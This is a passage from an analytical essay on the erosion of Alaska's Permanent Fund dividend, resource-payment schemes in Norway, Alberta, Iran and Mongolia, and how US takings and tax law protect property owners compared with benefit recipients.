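The full House then approved $992.4 million, or about $1,500 per recipient. The Senate reduced this to $674.1 million, enough for $1,000 each, and its figure became law (Legislative Finance Division, *2026 Legislature*, 2026). With the energy relief, the final payment was $1,200 (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026), and the state began sending it on 1 October.

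A supermajority rule thus worked against the dividend. It made Alaska's savings hard to spend, so the dividend was easier to cut when the two came into conflict.

### Schools, taxes and the dividend

The dividend competes with public services because Alaska has few other sources of money. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, the year it passed the first dividend law, and has no general sales tax. The fund pays for 50–60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Even at $1,000 a person, the 2025 dividend cost $685 million, more than any state department except education and health.

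For the budget that Dunleavy proposed for 2026–27, the Legislative Finance Division's *A Frank Budget Conversation* (2026) projects about $6.2 billion in revenue, including the withdrawal from the fund, and $5.4 billion in spending on everything except dividends. That leaves roughly $825 million, enough to pay each recipient a little over $1,200. A full dividend would have created a deficit of $1.5 billion and reduced the state's savings account from $3.0 billion to $1.6 billion in one year.

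The Legislative Finance Division projected that if the state paid the full dividend every year, kept services at the same level and raised no new taxes, it would drain the savings account by the 2028 fiscal year. The state would then have to fill the gap from the earnings reserve, which would run out by 2033. Under these projections, the state cannot afford the formula unless it also raises taxes or cuts services.

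Keithley argues that a dividend cut is a tax, and quotes Berman, who called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed". In 2025 a family of four received about $11,200 less than it would have under the formula. That is 28% of income for a family earning $40,000 and 2.8% for one earning $400,000. Oil companies and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere lose nothing. Under an income tax, the richer family and the out-of-state workers would pay more.

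This is a strong argument for an income tax over a dividend cut, but a weaker one for paying the full dividend whatever happens to services, because poorer families also rely more on public schools and Medicaid. An opinion piece in the Alaska Watchman (2026) estimates that an Alaskan who had received the missing money since 2016 and invested it in American shares would now have $32,683 more. This figure leaves out the taxes that person might have had to pay, or the services they would have lost.

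Governor Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election promising to restore the statutory dividend formula. In June 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of state spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska, to help fund a larger dividend. The vetoes provoked protests and a campaign to remove him from office, and he later accepted much smaller cuts. That year's dividend was $1,606, compared with the roughly $3,000 he had promised.

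Legislators who want to avoid both taxes and service cuts can easily appropriate less for dividends. A new tax needs a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, but the dividend shrinks if legislators fail to agree on a larger one.

### Attempts to put the dividend in the constitution

After the court's ruling, only a constitutional amendment could make the dividend automatic. Two thirds of each legislative chamber (27 of 40 representatives and 14 of 20 senators) must propose the amendment, and a majority of voters must approve it. Alaskans cannot bypass the legislature by petition, because the constitution does not allow initiatives to amend it or to appropriate money.

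Wielechowski, Dunleavy and others have proposed constitutional amendments since 2017, but the legislature has not sent any dividend guarantee to the voters. Supporters have disagreed about how much to guarantee. Some wanted the old formula, while Dunleavy proposed in 2021 to write the limit on withdrawals into the constitution and reserve half of each withdrawal for dividends. Alexei Painter, the legislature's budget director, warned that Dunleavy's plan would leave the state about $500 million short even if oil prices stayed high, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average*.

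At 2026 figures, an equal split would have paid about $3,100 a person and left services about $1.2 billion short. An amendment on these terms would commit the state to a tax increase or deep cuts, and a two-thirds majority of legislators has never agreed on either. Legislators who expected the cuts to fall on services had reason to prefer an annual argument they could sometimes win.

Campaigners had another chance in November 2022, when Alaskans voted on whether to hold a constitutional convention, a question the state must ask every ten years. Many supporters hoped a convention would guarantee the dividend. About 70% of voters rejected the convention. Opponents had warned that delegates could rewrite any part of the constitution, including its protection of abortion, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the dividend.

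The fund's trustees want a different amendment, which would merge the principal and the earnings reserve into a single endowment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. The state can now withdraw money only from the earnings reserve. If the reserve ran out, the state might be unable to pay for dividends or services even while the principal still held tens of billions of dollars. Merging the accounts would remove this risk, but it would not by itself entitle residents to any share of the withdrawals.

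### What survived the loss of the formula

The principal has survived every fiscal crisis since 1976. Spending it would require the approval of two thirds of legislators and a majority of voters. But the constitution protects only its nominal value. For the principal to keep up with inflation, the legislature has to move money into it from the earnings reserve. The 2026 budget set aside $1.49 billion for this, about what $59.4 billion of principal would lose in purchasing power in a year at 2.5% inflation.

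The state has also paid a dividend every year. By the end of 2024 it had distributed $31.3 billion, or $52,831 to anyone who had received every payment. Elections may help sustain the payments. The Juneau Empire noted in 2025 that legislators had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years since 2020. That is too few elections to prove much, and oil prices were unusually high in 2022, when the payment reached $3,284. In 2026, another election year, higher oil prices during the Iran war paid for an extra $200. Schools were due to receive $115 million from the same windfall (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

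Legislators followed the formula for 33 years without a court to enforce it, which is longer than many constitutional guarantees have lasted. They followed it while oil revenue paid for nearly everything else, and stopped when they needed the fund's earnings to run the government. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports that the fund provided $24.4 billion for dividends up to mid-2018 and has since provided $26.4 billion for dividends and services together. In the 2026 budget, the $1,000 dividend accounted for only 17% of the year's withdrawal.

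Most Alaskans could absorb these cuts because they also had wages. If automation made a public dividend most people's main income, a cut from $3,800 to $1,000 would be a disaster, and voters would presumably resist it much harder. But a government that could no longer tax wages would also depend more on the fund to pay for schools and hospitals, so it would compete with recipients for the money, as in Alaska.

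## Other national funds and resource payments

Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and has never paid its residents a dividend. Alberta, Iran and Mongolia have all paid cash to their people, and none has saved nearly as much. These cases are a test of the common belief that Alaska's regular cheques give residents a reason to defend the fund behind them.

### Norway: a large fund and no dividend

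The Norwegian state owns the Government Pension Fund outright. Under the Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, and money can normally leave only as a transfer to the national budget, which parliament must approve. The government must invest the main part, usually called the oil fund, outside Norway. It may not normally borrow to pay for its budget while the oil fund has money in it. Without this rule, a government could leave the fund untouched and borrow instead. The fund cannot sue or be sued, so no resident could take it to court for a share.

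Parliament could still pay a dividend by transferring money to the budget and voting to hand it out. It has instead spent the money on public services and pensions. This fits the Act's purposes of supporting pension spending and benefiting both present and future generations.

Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million residents. *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* (Vigsnæs and Tjoflot, 2026) lets readers look up their share of the fund, but nobody can sell that share or draw on it. The government's 2027 budget proposal would use 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about $11,400 per resident.

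The Act does not limit how much parliament may withdraw. Instead, governments since 2001 have followed a guideline to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first assumed a return of 4%. In February 2017 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2017) proposed lowering this to 3%, and the change took effect with the next year's budget.

The change had little effect on spending at the time. The government already planned to spend 225.6 billion kroner in 2017, about 3% of a fund then worth some 7,500 billion, according to a summary by AmCham Norway, the American chamber of commerce there. The old guideline would have allowed 300 billion, but the government had not planned to spend the difference. The fund has since grown so much that 3% of it now allows far more spending than 4% did then.

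When oil prices halved after 2014, the government did not have to cut public services in step, because the guideline ties spending to the value of the fund rather than to the year's oil revenue. The government could therefore draw more from the fund while less went in. The government has also saved windfalls. When the Iran war raised the forecast for 2026 oil and gas revenue to 721.1 billion kroner, it said the extra money should go into the fund, according to *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026).

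A long fall in share prices would be harder to absorb. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* expected fund money to cover 26.8% of budget spending, up from 21.5% in 2024, and warned that this made the budget more vulnerable. If the fund lost a third of its value and did not recover, 3% of what remained would be about 440 billion kroner, 168 billion less than planned for 2027. Under the guideline, governments should spread such adjustments over several years. No court could force them to do so, and a simple majority in parliament could abandon the guideline.

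### Alberta: deposits that stopped

In 1976, the year Alaskans voted for their fund, Alberta's legislature created the Heritage Savings Trust Fund by ordinary law. At first the province deposited 30% of its yearly income from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources and left the investment earnings in the fund, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. In mid-1982 it began to move the earnings into its general budget. It cut the deposits to 15% the following year and suspended them in April 1987, when the fund held C$12.7 billion.

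According to the Fraser Institute's *heritage savings and trust fund*, the province faced a massive deficit in 1987, and deposits did not resume for almost two decades and then lasted only two years.

Nobody in Alberta lost a cheque when deposits stopped in 1987, so few people had a personal reason to object. In 1995 the government asked residents what to do with the fund and received more than 50,000 responses, which favoured keeping it for future generations, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Fund*. People who answer such a survey probably support the fund more than other residents do. A new law in 1996 ended the use of the fund for building projects and economic development and allowed it to keep some of its income, according to the Government of Alberta (2012), but did not bring back the deposits. By September 2006 the fund was worth C$15.4 billion. Canadian prices had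 risen by nearly 60% since 1987, so it would have needed about C$20 billion to keep its purchasing power.

That year Alberta also sent every resident C$400. Oil and gas had given the province a surplus of C$7.4 billion, and Premier Ralph Klein announced a "Prosperity Bonus" that cost C$1.4 billion, according to Fawcett's *Heritage Trust Fund*. The money came from the surplus rather than the fund, and residents gained no right to a second payment. The province's 2006 budget allocated C$1 billion to the fund, less than the cheques cost. Peter Lougheed, who had created the fund as premier, protested in a newspaper that oil money the province did not save would largely go on inessential things.

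### Iran: a fixed payment and rising prices

Iran's payment did not come from a fund. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of bread and energy, which it had subsidised for decades, and began paying 455,000 rials a month, about $45, for every Iranian. For an average household this came to two thirds of the minimum wage. The government had intended to pay only poorer families but could not identify them, according to the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East. About 95% of households signed up, and the Forum's researchers found that the poverty rate fell from 22.5% to 10.6%.

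The reform law assigned half of the proceeds from higher prices to households and the rest to industry and the government. But the government promised households more than the price rises brought in and printed money to cover the difference, as the Economic Research Forum explains. About a year and a half into the programme, tighter sanctions cut oil exports by half and the currency collapsed. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose, so its real value fell without the government or parliament having to vote for a cut.

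Iran's central bank put inflation at 21.5%, 30.5%, 34.7%, 15.6% and 11.9% in the five Iranian years from March 2011. Prices therefore rose by a factor of

1.215 × 1.305 × 1.347 × 1.156 × 1.119 ≈ 2.76.

After five years, inflation had cut the purchasing power of the monthly 455,000-rial payment by 64%, to what about 165,000 rials had bought at the start. The payment's dollar value fell sooner, to about $18 at the official exchange rate by December 2013, according to Karimov, a reporter for the Azerbaijani news agency Trend.

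Linking the payment to prices would not have been enough to save it. The money came from fuel prices set in rials, and when inflation made the reform unpopular, parliament froze them. Inflation then eroded both the revenue and the payment. Raising the payment anyway would have required the government to print even more money. In 2022 Iran introduced much larger payments but left out the richest households.

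### Mongolia: cash now or shares later

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, both main parties promised citizens a share of the country's mining wealth. In 2009 parliament created the Human Development Fund to collect mining revenue and pay it out. For 2010 it approved 120,000 tugriks per person, and adults began collecting a first instalment of 70,000 that April, according to *Adults can now receive Tgs70,000 from HDF* (2010).

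The plans for 2012, another election year, were far bigger. *MNT 2.4 trillion to be distributed to citizens by HDF* (2011) reports that every citizen was to get 128,000 tugriks by July. About 600,000 older and disabled people would receive a further 1 million tugriks, then around $800. The other 2.2 million citizens could choose between 1 million tugriks in cash and mining shares of the same value.

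In 2011 Mongolia's government gave citizens 20% of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that manages a huge coal deposit. Each citizen received 1,072 shares. The company was deep in debt, partly because the state had made it borrow to fund cash payments to citizens, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The state kept the controlling stake and decided how much the company borrowed and, later, whether it paid dividends.

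Weeks before the election, the government offered to buy the shares of anyone who did not want to wait for the company to list on a stock exchange. More than half the country took the cash, at a cost of about $1 billion, a tenth of national income, according to a press report on assa.mn. This was sensible because the offer of 1 million tugriks for 1,072 shares valued the whole company at about $11 billion, more than Mongolia's annual income, when the mine was barely developed.

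The universal cash payments stopped in mid-2012, and coal prices fell. Parliament later replaced the Human Development Fund with a savings fund. The coal company spent years using revenue from exports to China to repay its creditors. It finished repaying them in 2017 and made a profit of nearly 1 trillion tugriks in 2019. AKIpress' *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April* (2024) reports a 2023 dividend of 266 tugriks a share, or 285,000 tugriks (about $84) for someone with 1,072 shares. The news site gogo.mn (2024) put the figure at 350,000 tugriks by the end of 2024. The shares survived the slump that ended the cash payments, but shareholders had to wait while the company repaid its creditors.

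Shares given out on one date also exclude everyone born later. A fifth of the company is 3 billion shares, enough to give 1,072 each to 2.8 million people. Mongolia has since opened a savings account for every citizen, funded by dividends from state mining companies, and the Mongolian Ministry of Labor and Social Protection's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens' Individual Savings Accounts* (2025) reports 3,565,966 accounts. At least 750,000 citizens therefore lack a full set of shares. These citizens have savings accounts too, but each account held only 138,900 tugriks, and the law reserves the money for purposes such as health care and education.

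### Do cheques create defenders?

The case for paying cheques from a public fund rests largely on Alaska, where voters refused in 1999 to let the state spend its fund's earnings on the budget. For the argument to hold elsewhere, recipients must notice a threat to their payment and connect it with the fund. They must also prefer a larger fund later to a larger cheque now.

Mongolia's voters had little reason to prefer the fund. The parties competed to promise them money from a mine that had hardly opened, and the state borrowed to keep the promise. The payments created a group of voters who supported spending. Attitudes may not have changed much since. In February 2025, shareholders could vote on how to use their coal dividends. Of the first 256,000 to respond, 243,000 chose cash and 12,000 chose savings (gogo.mn, 2025).

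Iranians did mobilise over their payment. Brookings' *Iran* describes a crowd in Tehran in February 2011, two months after the programme began, protesting that their applications had gone missing. But a missing payment is much easier to protest against than one that loses 2% of its value every month. Iran had no fund to defend, so it does not test the claim directly, but it shows that recipients may fail to protect even the payment itself.

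Norway's fund has grown without paying cheques to citizens. The people who use the hospitals and pensions it helps to finance plausibly defend it, but they would also gain from higher withdrawals, so their support does not explain why parliament has kept withdrawals to 3%.

A Hoover Institution essay, written in response to a proposed public fund for AI wealth, argues that a fund's success depends on how it is governed. Its main example is Canada's national pension fund, which has more than C$700 billion, keeps its assets separate from the government's and has directors chosen for their expertise. Changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Such rules can protect a fund's investments from political interference, but good investment management does not determine how much a government saves or withdraws. Alberta directed its fund to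 focus on financial returns in 1996, but the province still deposited nothing for years. The managers of Norway's fund have no say over how much parliament withdraws.

The best evidence for dividend cheques is the contrast between Alberta and Alaska. Both began saving oil money in 1976, but only Alaska, which paid a dividend, built a fund that is large for its population. However, Alaska's constitution also required deposits and protected the principal, and either difference could account for the result.

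Norway shows that a fund can last without paying cheques, and Mongolia shows that paying cheques does not guarantee saving. The four cases cannot establish how much a dividend improves a fund's chances of lasting, because the countries also differ in wealth per person, political institutions and exposure to sanctions.

None of the four had to support a population without wages, either. Norway's 2026 budget included 1,560 billion kroner in expected taxes from the economy outside oil and gas, more than three times the planned transfer from the fund. Without those taxes, 3% of even this fund would cover only about 30% of the government's spending.

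## What property law protects owners from, and what it does not

Anyone who owns shares in a company can sue whoever takes them, including the state, but no Norwegian can sue for a share of the country's oil fund. Under the Takings Clause of the US constitution, the government owes owners "just compensation" when it takes their property for public use, but it owes benefit recipients nothing when it cuts their benefits. The clause also stops officials from singling out one owner to pay for something that benefits everybody. Shareholders can also collect dividends without waiting for legislators to approve the money each year.

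Owners who win compensation from a government can have trouble collecting it. Congress created a permanent appropriation to pay court judgments against the federal government, but many state and local bodies have none. State courts awarded property owners in New Orleans more than $10 million for damage from a drainage project, but the water board did not pay. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the owners had no constitutional right to prompt payment.

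### From a right to keep to a right to be paid

Marvin and Laura Horne grew and packed raisins in California. Under a 1937 farm law, a committee drawn largely from the raisin trade could make growers hand over part of their crop free of charge, to keep prices stable. It demanded 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. Growers were owed any profit left after the committee disposed of the raisins and covered its costs, but in one of those years there was none. The Hornes refused to take part and turned away the government trucks that came for their raisins. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

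The Hornes won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Eight of the nine justices agreed that the reserve was a physical taking, in which the government acquires or occupies the property itself. The government must pay for such a taking, however small the loss or good the reason. In an earlier case, the Court had held that a law requiring a landlord to accept a cable box on her roof was also a taking. In *Horne*, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's argument that crops deserve less protection than land, writing that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home".

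A regulatory taking is a restriction on the use of property that goes "too far". To decide whether a restriction does, courts weigh its economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose. New York City, for example, paid nothing when it stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that limiting raisin production might cost a grower as much as making the grower hand over raisins for a reserve, but he treated the two differently because the constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends".

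This distinction matters to shareholders because a government can destroy most of a company's value without taking any of its shares, for example by capping its prices or refusing it a licence. The Supreme Court has said that owners of personal property, which includes shares, should expect that new regulation might make it "economically worthless". In 1979 it upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, because the owners could still keep them, give them away or leave them to their heirs. A ban on selling shares might survive for the same reason.

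Even a physical taking is lawful if the government pays. In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Hawaii to force large landowners to sell land to the tenants who lived on it. The Court held that breaking up concentrated ownership was a legitimate public purpose, so the state could take the land as long as the owners were paid.

The difference can be large when values change fast. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. The following January the government raised that price to $35. Someone who handed in $10,000 of gold got $10,000 and missed a gain of about $6,900. If a government bought out the owners of AI companies shortly before a boom, the owners could receive full compensation and still lose most of what their shares would have earned.

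### Homes sold for unpaid tax

Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on her flat in Minnesota. The county seized the flat, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money. Minnesota law gave former owners no claim to the surplus, so the county argued that Tyler had no property right to it.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023). A state cannot avoid paying compensation by "disavowing traditional property interests" in the assets it wants. Minnesota law gave the owner the surplus when a bank foreclosed, and English and American law had long done the same after tax sales. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Holds Forfeiture of Tax Sale Surplus Proceeds* quotes the Court's statement that a taxpayer must render unto Caesar what is Caesar's, "but no more". The county could collect its $15,000 but had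 to account for the other $25,000.

*Tyler* shows the clearest legal difference between property and benefits. An owner can appeal to centuries of practice that no single legislature controls, while under *Roth* a benefit recipient owns only what the statute grants, and the legislature may rewrite the statute.

Compensation can still fall well below a property's value. Isabella County, Michigan, said the Pung family owed $2,241.93 in property tax and sold their home at auction for $76,008. The county had assessed the home at $194,400, and the buyer resold it within eighteen months for $195,000. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito held that after a fairly conducted tax sale the family could claim only the auction surplus of $73,766.07, not the market value. That left them about $118,000 worse off than if they had received the home's assessed value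 minus the tax debt.

Alito illustrated the reason with a home worth $100,000, a tax debt of $20,000 and an auction price of $60,000. If the owner could claim the market value less the debt, the county would owe $80,000, which is $20,000 more than the sale raised. Governments would have to stop collecting taxes this way. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed only in part, stressed that the Pungs had never owed the tax. A tribunal had already ruled in their favour, but the assessor had charged them again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) calls the decision the Court's worst takings ruling in a long time.

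The ruling assumes that owners who receive proper notice can generally avoid a tax sale by borrowing against the home or selling it themselves. Households without wages would find it harder to borrow. A family that owned its home outright and lived on a public payment could lose much of the home's value if the payment came late or fell short of the tax bill.

### Why taxes are not takings

A tax takes property without compensation, but American courts almost never treat it as a taking. In 2013 the Supreme Court said it was "beyond dispute" that taxes are not takings. The top rate of federal income tax reached 94% in 1944, and high earners had no claim to compensation. The Court has left open the possibility that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but it has rarely found one.

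A taking usually removes a particular asset from a particular owner, while a tax applies at a stated rate to everyone in a category the law defines, and taxpayers decide what to sell to pay it. But the distinction depends partly on how the law is written. If Congress had taxed income from raisins at 47%, the Hornes would almost certainly have had to pay.

Governments have a weaker legal case when they take the asset itself. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland require oyster packers to hand over 10% of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. *Horne* distinguished that case because the oysters had originally belonged to the state. A levy that companies could pay only in their own shares, such as the proposed 50% levy on AI company stock, would resemble the raisin reserve more than an ordinary tax.

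### Direct taxes and *Moore*

The US constitution separately restricts "direct" federal taxes, which Congress must apportion among the states by population. This means setting the rates so that each state produces the same revenue per head, as the Independence Institute explained in *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About "Direct" and "Indirect" Taxes* (2024). Suppose two states have 10 million residents each, but taxable wealth is $2 trillion in one and $200 billion in the other. To raise $10 billion from each, Congress would have to tax wealth at 0.5% in the rich state and 5% in the poor one. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law, so classifying a tax as direct makes it almost impossible to impose.

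The Constitution requires direct taxes to be apportioned among the states by population, but it does not define "direct tax." Until 1895 the Supreme Court applied the term narrowly, mainly to taxes on land and on each person. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* that year, it struck down an income tax because part of it fell on income from property, which the Court held to be a direct tax. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 exempted income taxes from apportionment, but not taxes on property itself.

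Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested in an Indian company that did not distribute its profits. A 2017 law imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for such profits. The Moores' share was about $508,000 and their tax $14,729, according to *Corporations Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The Moores argued that they had received no income, so the tax was a direct tax on their shares. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2, reasoning that the company had received income and Congress could attribute that income to its owners.

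The ruling expressly left open whether taxes on "holdings, wealth, or net worth" or on appreciation are constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income*. The question about appreciation matters because billionaires' shares can rise in value for decades without being sold.

Scholars disagree about how the Court would rule on a wealth tax. In *Law Professors Urge Supreme Court to Uphold Repatriation Tax*, Ackerman, Fishkin and Forbath argued that *Pollock* was a mistake. Another brief, in Tax Notes' *Amici Urge Supreme Court to Uphold Mandatory Repatriation Tax*, maintained that only head taxes and taxes on real estate are direct, which would let Congress tax shares without apportionment. Batchelder, Glogower and colleagues (2024) thought that the logic of *Moore* undercut attempts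 to sharply limit Congress's taxing power. The Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* drew the opposite conclusion, relying on the majority's hint that a tax on net worth might be a tax on property.

Heritage's prediction is the better one for the present Court. Four justices wrote separately that Congress may not tax a gain as income until the owner has realised it, such as by selling. A federal wealth tax would need the votes of all five others, and some of them took care not to endorse one. American owners may therefore have constitutional protection against the most direct way of taxing concentrated wealth, though Congress could still tax their income, sales and estates. The apportionment rule does not bind the states.

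### California's billionaire tax

California came close to using that freedom in 2026. A health workers' union collected signatures for Proposition 40, which qualified on 17 June, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*. It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of anyone with at least $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Since that date had already passed, billionaires could not avoid the tax by leaving after the vote.

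The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* sets out how the tax would have worked. The rate would have risen gradually between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so a person with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million. Taxpayers could have spread payment over five years, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. The tax would have excluded directly held real estate and most pensions. Officials would normally have valued a private company at its book value plus 7.5 times its average annual profit. They would also have presumed that an owner's stake was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 5% of the stock and 40% of the votes would therefore have been taxed on 40% of the company unless they proved with an appraisal that this was far too high.

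The tax's drafters expected lawsuits. They wrote the tax into the state constitution, called it an excise on "sustaining excessive accumulations of wealth", and let opponents challenge the law as a whole before paying.

The union promised $100 billion in revenue, which is 5% of the roughly $2 trillion that the state's about 200 billionaires owned. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* replied that departing billionaires would cost the state a net $25 billion in income tax, as well as revenue from their businesses.

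Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, reports that voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents had spent $378 million to defeat it. Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed it. Because the measure failed, the courts did not have to rule on whether the tax was constitutional.

Besides a reprieve, owners gained Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Billionaires supplied $159 million for the measure. Its supporters presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It passed narrowly, and only another popular vote can undo it (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The union has said it may try again in 2028.

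In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, so they were not against taxing the rich in general. Voters in Washington and Colorado also supported new or higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. But a founder who keeps their shares can have enormous wealth and little taxable income. Owners have now entrenched their protection against a tax on that wealth, while no campaign has managed to entrench Alaska's dividend.

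### Promises in the form of a contract

A contractual promise from the government can also be property. During the First World War the United States sold insurance to its soldiers, who paid premiums for it. In March 1933 Congress tried to save money by repealing the laws behind many of the policies. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that the policies were contracts, and therefore property, which Congress could not cancel simply to spend less. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that doing so would be "an act of repudiation". He contrasted the policies with veterans' pensions, which were gratuities that Congress could withdraw at any time. In *Flemming*, the Court later treated Social Security more like those pensions than like the insurance.

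Brandeis also warned that a right against the government might have no remedy. Nobody may sue the United States without its consent, and Congress can withdraw that consent even from people with valid contracts. The policyholders won partly because Congress had not clearly withdrawn it.

A year later, an investor named Perry learned that a valid contract may offer little protection. He held a $10,000 bond from 1918, which the government had promised to repay in gold coin "of the present standard of value". In 1933 Congress declared such clauses void, and in January 1934 Roosevelt reduced the gold content of the dollar by 41%. Perry demanded $16,931.25, the number of new dollars that contained as much gold as 10,000 old ones.

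In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held that Congress had no power to break its promise to repay government bonds in gold. But the Court voted five to four to deny Perry damages because he could not show a loss. The law no longer let him hold gold coin or sell it abroad at the higher price, and the dollar had not lost buying power at home. Consumer prices were about 10% lower than in 1918, when the government issued his $10,000 bond, so the same sum bought more. In a companion case, the Court let Congress void gold clauses in private contracts. That August, Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits over gold clauses.

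Hughes's point about prices is reasonable, but his argument about gold is circular, because the government itself had passed the laws that made the gold worthless to Perry. Politics may explain the result better. Roosevelt had drafted a speech announcing that he would not let a ruling against the government take effect, and the Court avoided that confrontation.

The 2008 bailout of the insurer AIG had a similar outcome at first. The government demanded almost 80% of the company in return for an $85 billion loan. In 2015 a judge ruled that the government had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because they would probably have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed the case because the claim belonged to the company rather than to its shareholders. A contract or a share lets its holder claim compensation for a loss, but in a crisis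 the government can often argue that the holder would have lost the money anyway.

### The German and Japanese levies

West Germany and Japan went much further than California's proposal, and both did so mainly by taxing instead of confiscating.

West Germany's currency reform of June 1948 turned a bank balance of 100 Reichsmarks into 6.50 Deutschmarks, while people who owned houses or factories kept them. Millions of others had lost their property to bombing or had fled from the east. The Equalisation of Burdens Act of 1952 imposed a levy of 50% on the net assets that people and companies had held on 21 June 1948, with relief for small holdings. The money paid for pensions, housing loans and partial compensation for those who had lost property.

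Owners could pay the levy in quarterly instalments until 1979. A firm assessed at DM 200,000 owed DM 100,000, or about DM 3,300 a year over thirty years, which was 1.7% of its assessed value before interest. Most owners could pay this out of income and did not have to sell assets. The levy was based on 1948 assessments, so its burden also shrank as prices more than doubled and national income in marks grew about tenfold by 1979. Large fortunes survived because a levy of half of assessed wealth had become a modest annual tax.

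Germany's Basic Law protects property and requires compensation for expropriation. It also lists one-off capital levies among the taxes that the federal government may collect, so the constitution allows another such levy.

Japan acted faster. In November 1946, under American occupation, it introduced a levy on net assets above ¥100,000, with rates rising from 25% to 90% on wealth above ¥15 million. The state collected most of the money within about two years, and many wealthy families paid in land and securities because they did not have the cash. In the same year, Japan recognised its wartime debts to companies but taxed the claims at 100% above a small exemption, so the creditors' valid contracts did not protect anything above that amount.

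The economist Barry Eichengreen attributed the success of Japan's levy to the occupation, which prevented owners from using the normal political process to delay the levy while they moved their wealth out of reach.

Under Japan's land reform, the government compulsorily bought all the farmland of absentee landlords, and most of what resident landlords rented out, and sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from about 46% to 10%. The government compensated landlords, but largely in long-term bonds and at a price fixed before the worst of the post-war inflation. According to the sociologist Ronald Dore, the official price of a tenth of a hectare of rice land would have bought more than 3,000 packets of cigarettes in 1939, but only 13 by 1948.

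A landlord sued under Japan's new constitution, which, like the American one, promises "just compensation". In 1953 the Japanese Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that compensation must be reasonable in the economic conditions of the time but need not match the market price. The landlords had more success with parliament, which voted them an additional payment in 1965, when they were still an organised group.

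The contrast with Germany suggests that the payment period can matter more than the rate. An owner who pays 50% over thirty years keeps the asset and its future growth, while one who pays 90% at once does not. The effect of Japan's levy on inequality is less clear, because the income share of the richest 1% had already collapsed during the war. The levy and the land reform probably did more to keep that share from recovering than to lower it. Both countries had lost a war and were under foreign occupation when they began to redistribute, so they show what property law permits but are weak evidence of how often governments will redistribute.

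### Safer for whom?

Property is much safer than a benefit when a government targets one person. Congress could end Ephram Nestor's pension because of his politics, but it would have had to pay him if it had seized his house for the same reason. The legal advantage is small against a general measure, because Congress can tax everyone's dividends as freely as it can cut everyone's benefits.

The protection that remains favours large owners. They can pay for years of litigation and a ballot campaign, spread their assets across countries, and meet a tax bill without selling their home. If automation concentrated wealth further, they would have more money to do this. But there would also be few of them, and a tax on them alone would be as lawful as any other.

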